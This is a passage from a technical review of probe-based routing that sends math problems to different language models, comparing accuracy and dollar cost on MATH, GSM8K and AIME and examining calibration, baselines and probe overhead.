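Abstaining before the answer starts, based on the question alone, saves more computation than stopping partway through the answer. At a 10% abstention rate, stopping partway saved 63 to 86% as many tokens as the question-only method. At a 90% rate, it saved 92 to 95% as many.

### Choosing a model for each problem

Instead of declining a problem, a system can send it to another model. Lugoloobi and colleagues built such a router for five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen 7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. A separate probe for each option i predicts its probability of success pᵢ on the problem. The router picks the option with the highest value of

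pᵢ − λcᵢ

where cᵢ is the option's average output cost on the training problems, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

Suppose a router scores each model by its predicted success minus λ times its cost, and must choose between a cheap model with a predicted success of 0.90 and a cost of 0.2 and an expensive one with 0.95 and 1.0. With λ = 0.05, the cheap model scores 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89 and the expensive one 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the router picks the expensive one. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 0.88 and 0.85, so it picks the cheap one. Calibration matters because the rule compares probabilities from different probes. If the expensive model's probe gave 0.99 instead of 0.95, the router would pick the expensive model at λ = 0.1 too.

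The table gives accuracy under majority voting over five answers and the cost in dollars for the whole test set. The text-based router estimates problem difficulty and model ability from text embeddings. Perfect knowledge means the router is given in advance which options will succeed. The probe router's row uses the λ at which the router matches the accuracy of high effort.

| | MATH | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
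|---|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7%, $3.28 | 94.5%, $0.43 | 10.0%, $0.04 |
| Always GPT-OSS, low effort | 86.6%, $4.00 | 90.0%, $0.39 | 40.0%, $0.07 |
| Always GPT-OSS, medium effort | 91.4%, $11.78 | 93.3%, $0.82 | 83.3%, $0.49 |
| Always GPT-OSS, high effort | 92.0%, $40.00 | 94.4%, $2.14 | 93.3%, $1.74 |
| Random choice | 88.9%, $15.43 | 91.8%, $0.99 | 43.3%, $0.52 |
| Text-based router | 92.0%, $38.60 | 94.1%, $2.01 | 80.0%, $0.95 |
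| Probe router | 92.1%, $12.56 | 94.5%, $0.47 | 93.3%, $1.13 |
| Perfect knowledge | 95.7%, $6.37 | 97.8%, $0.40 | 93.3%, $0.55 |

On MATH, the probe router costs 69% less than always using high effort, which the paper rounds to 70%. On AIME 2025, the paper reports a saving of 37%, but its dollar figures give 34 to 35%. That set has only 30 problems, so its results are noisy. Choosing randomly among the five options solved 43% of the problems, although the options average 57%.

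The text-based router is a weak comparison. It sent 94% of MATH problems to GPT-OSS at high effort, so it rarely chose any other option, and the table shows only one of its settings. Even well-tuned routers often have little advantage. *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which compares ten routing methods on 21 datasets, found that most performed about equally well when tested the same way, and that several did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

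### Individual problems or averages?

Most of the 70% saving doesn't require predictions about individual problems. An operator who always used medium effort on MATH would also pay about 70% less than for high effort, and would lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. It is fairer to compare the router's cost with that of medium effort at the same accuracy, 91.4%. Interpolating between the reported settings gives a cost of about $9.60 for the router, 19% less than always using medium effort. A simpler router in the same paper matches medium effort's accuracy at 17% lower cost. It appears to use Qwen2.5-Math-7B by default and switch to GPT-OSS at medium effort when predicted success is below 0.6.

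The probes do distinguish between problems, however. When the router ignores cost (λ = 0), it solves 93.0% of MATH, one percentage point more than any single option, and still costs less than always using high effort. Part of this gain might come from recognising a problem's topic, but the experiment doesn't include a router that knows only the branch of mathematics for comparison. A router with perfect knowledge would solve 95.7%, although some of the remaining gap is due to luck in the sampled answers, which no probe could predict.

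On GSM8K, choosing a model for each problem brings almost no benefit. At the matched setting, the router sends only 47% of problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 49% to GPT-OSS at low effort, although Lugoloobi and colleagues write that it identifies the Qwen model as the best choice. This routing costs slightly more than always using the Qwen model, for the same accuracy. The large saving over high effort comes from having a cheap model that is just as accurate.

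*Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) uses a baseline that assigns problems to models at random in fixed proportions. For example, sending half the problems to each of two models gives an accuracy and a cost halfway between theirs. A router that can't beat the best such mix has gained nothing from its predictions.

They trained linear probes on the activations of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether each of five larger options would succeed and how long its answer would be. At the same accuracy, their router cost at least 23% less than the mix on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and at least 15% less on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024. But when they assumed a fixed output length for each option, as most routers do, the same success probes no longer beat the mix on AIME. A reasoning model may write ten times as much on one problem as on another, so its average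 price poorly predicts the price of a particular answer.

The predicted success probabilities also helped to predict the cost of an answer, because harder problems generally got longer answers, as on AMC. When Milios and Pal used these probabilities to estimate each answer's length, the cost on AIME was within about 4% of the cost with a separate length probe.

The router didn't improve on the best single model in the pool, which was also fairly cheap. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 98.3% of the AIME problems at about a quarter of the cost of GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, which solved 97.0%. On seven of nine datasets, the router's most accurate setting was 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best model. Routing helps only when the models have different strengths or a cheap one solves many of the problems.

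### Settings chosen in advance

Lugoloobi and colleagues vary λ on the test problems and don't describe how to choose it before seeing the outcomes, as an operator must. When Milios and Pal did this using separate problems, accuracy missed its target by 2.2 to 5.3 points on six datasets. Even the smallest of these misses is larger than the 1.7-point gap on MATH between medium effort and the probe router's best accuracy with the extra input costs included.

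Paganelli and colleagues also fixed λ on validation problems, and their experiment shows the effect of calibration. Always using GPT-OSS at high effort solved 85.9% of the translated MATH problems, while a router with English-trained probes solved 80.8%. Recalibrating the probes on problems from all ten languages raised the router's score to 85.0%. Each probe still ranked the problems in the same order, so the improvement came from making the predicted probabilities more comparable across models. Recalibration also made the router use more expensive models more often, which cut its cost saving from 34% to 11%.

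With probes trained on all ten languages, the router solved 86.6% of the problems and saved 13%. That accuracy (95% interval 84.8% to 88.3%) isn't clearly different from 85.9%. A second setting, chosen to match high effort on the validation problems, solved 85.5% and saved 23%.

### The cost of reading the activations

A router with a separate probe for each model has to pass every problem through every model before choosing one. Each pass processes only the prompt, which takes much less computation than writing an answer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues included these passes, the total cost at λ = 1 rose by about 4% on MATH and 5% on GSM8K. Some of that increase may come from slightly different routing, because the accuracies changed too. The extra passes matter most when answers are short and take little computation to generate. These figures leave out the memory needed to keep every model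 loaded, and the method can't work for a commercial model whose activations are private.

Reading one model's activations to predict the success of all the others avoids both problems. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 large models, several of them closed, on general benchmarks. Reading the activations added 0.76% to the cost. The best single model was 65.4% accurate. Their neural network beat it by 10.9 points, and the best text-only router beat it by 8.3. Activations from another model often predicted success better than the target model's own. That fits the finding of Ashuach and colleagues that a model's own activations have no advantage on mathematics, and it makes routing cheaper because the router doesn't need activations from every target model.

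The router still needs graded answers from every candidate model on problems like the ones it will route. When Varshney and colleagues removed one hard benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, from the training data, the router's accuracy on that benchmark fell by 11.4 points.
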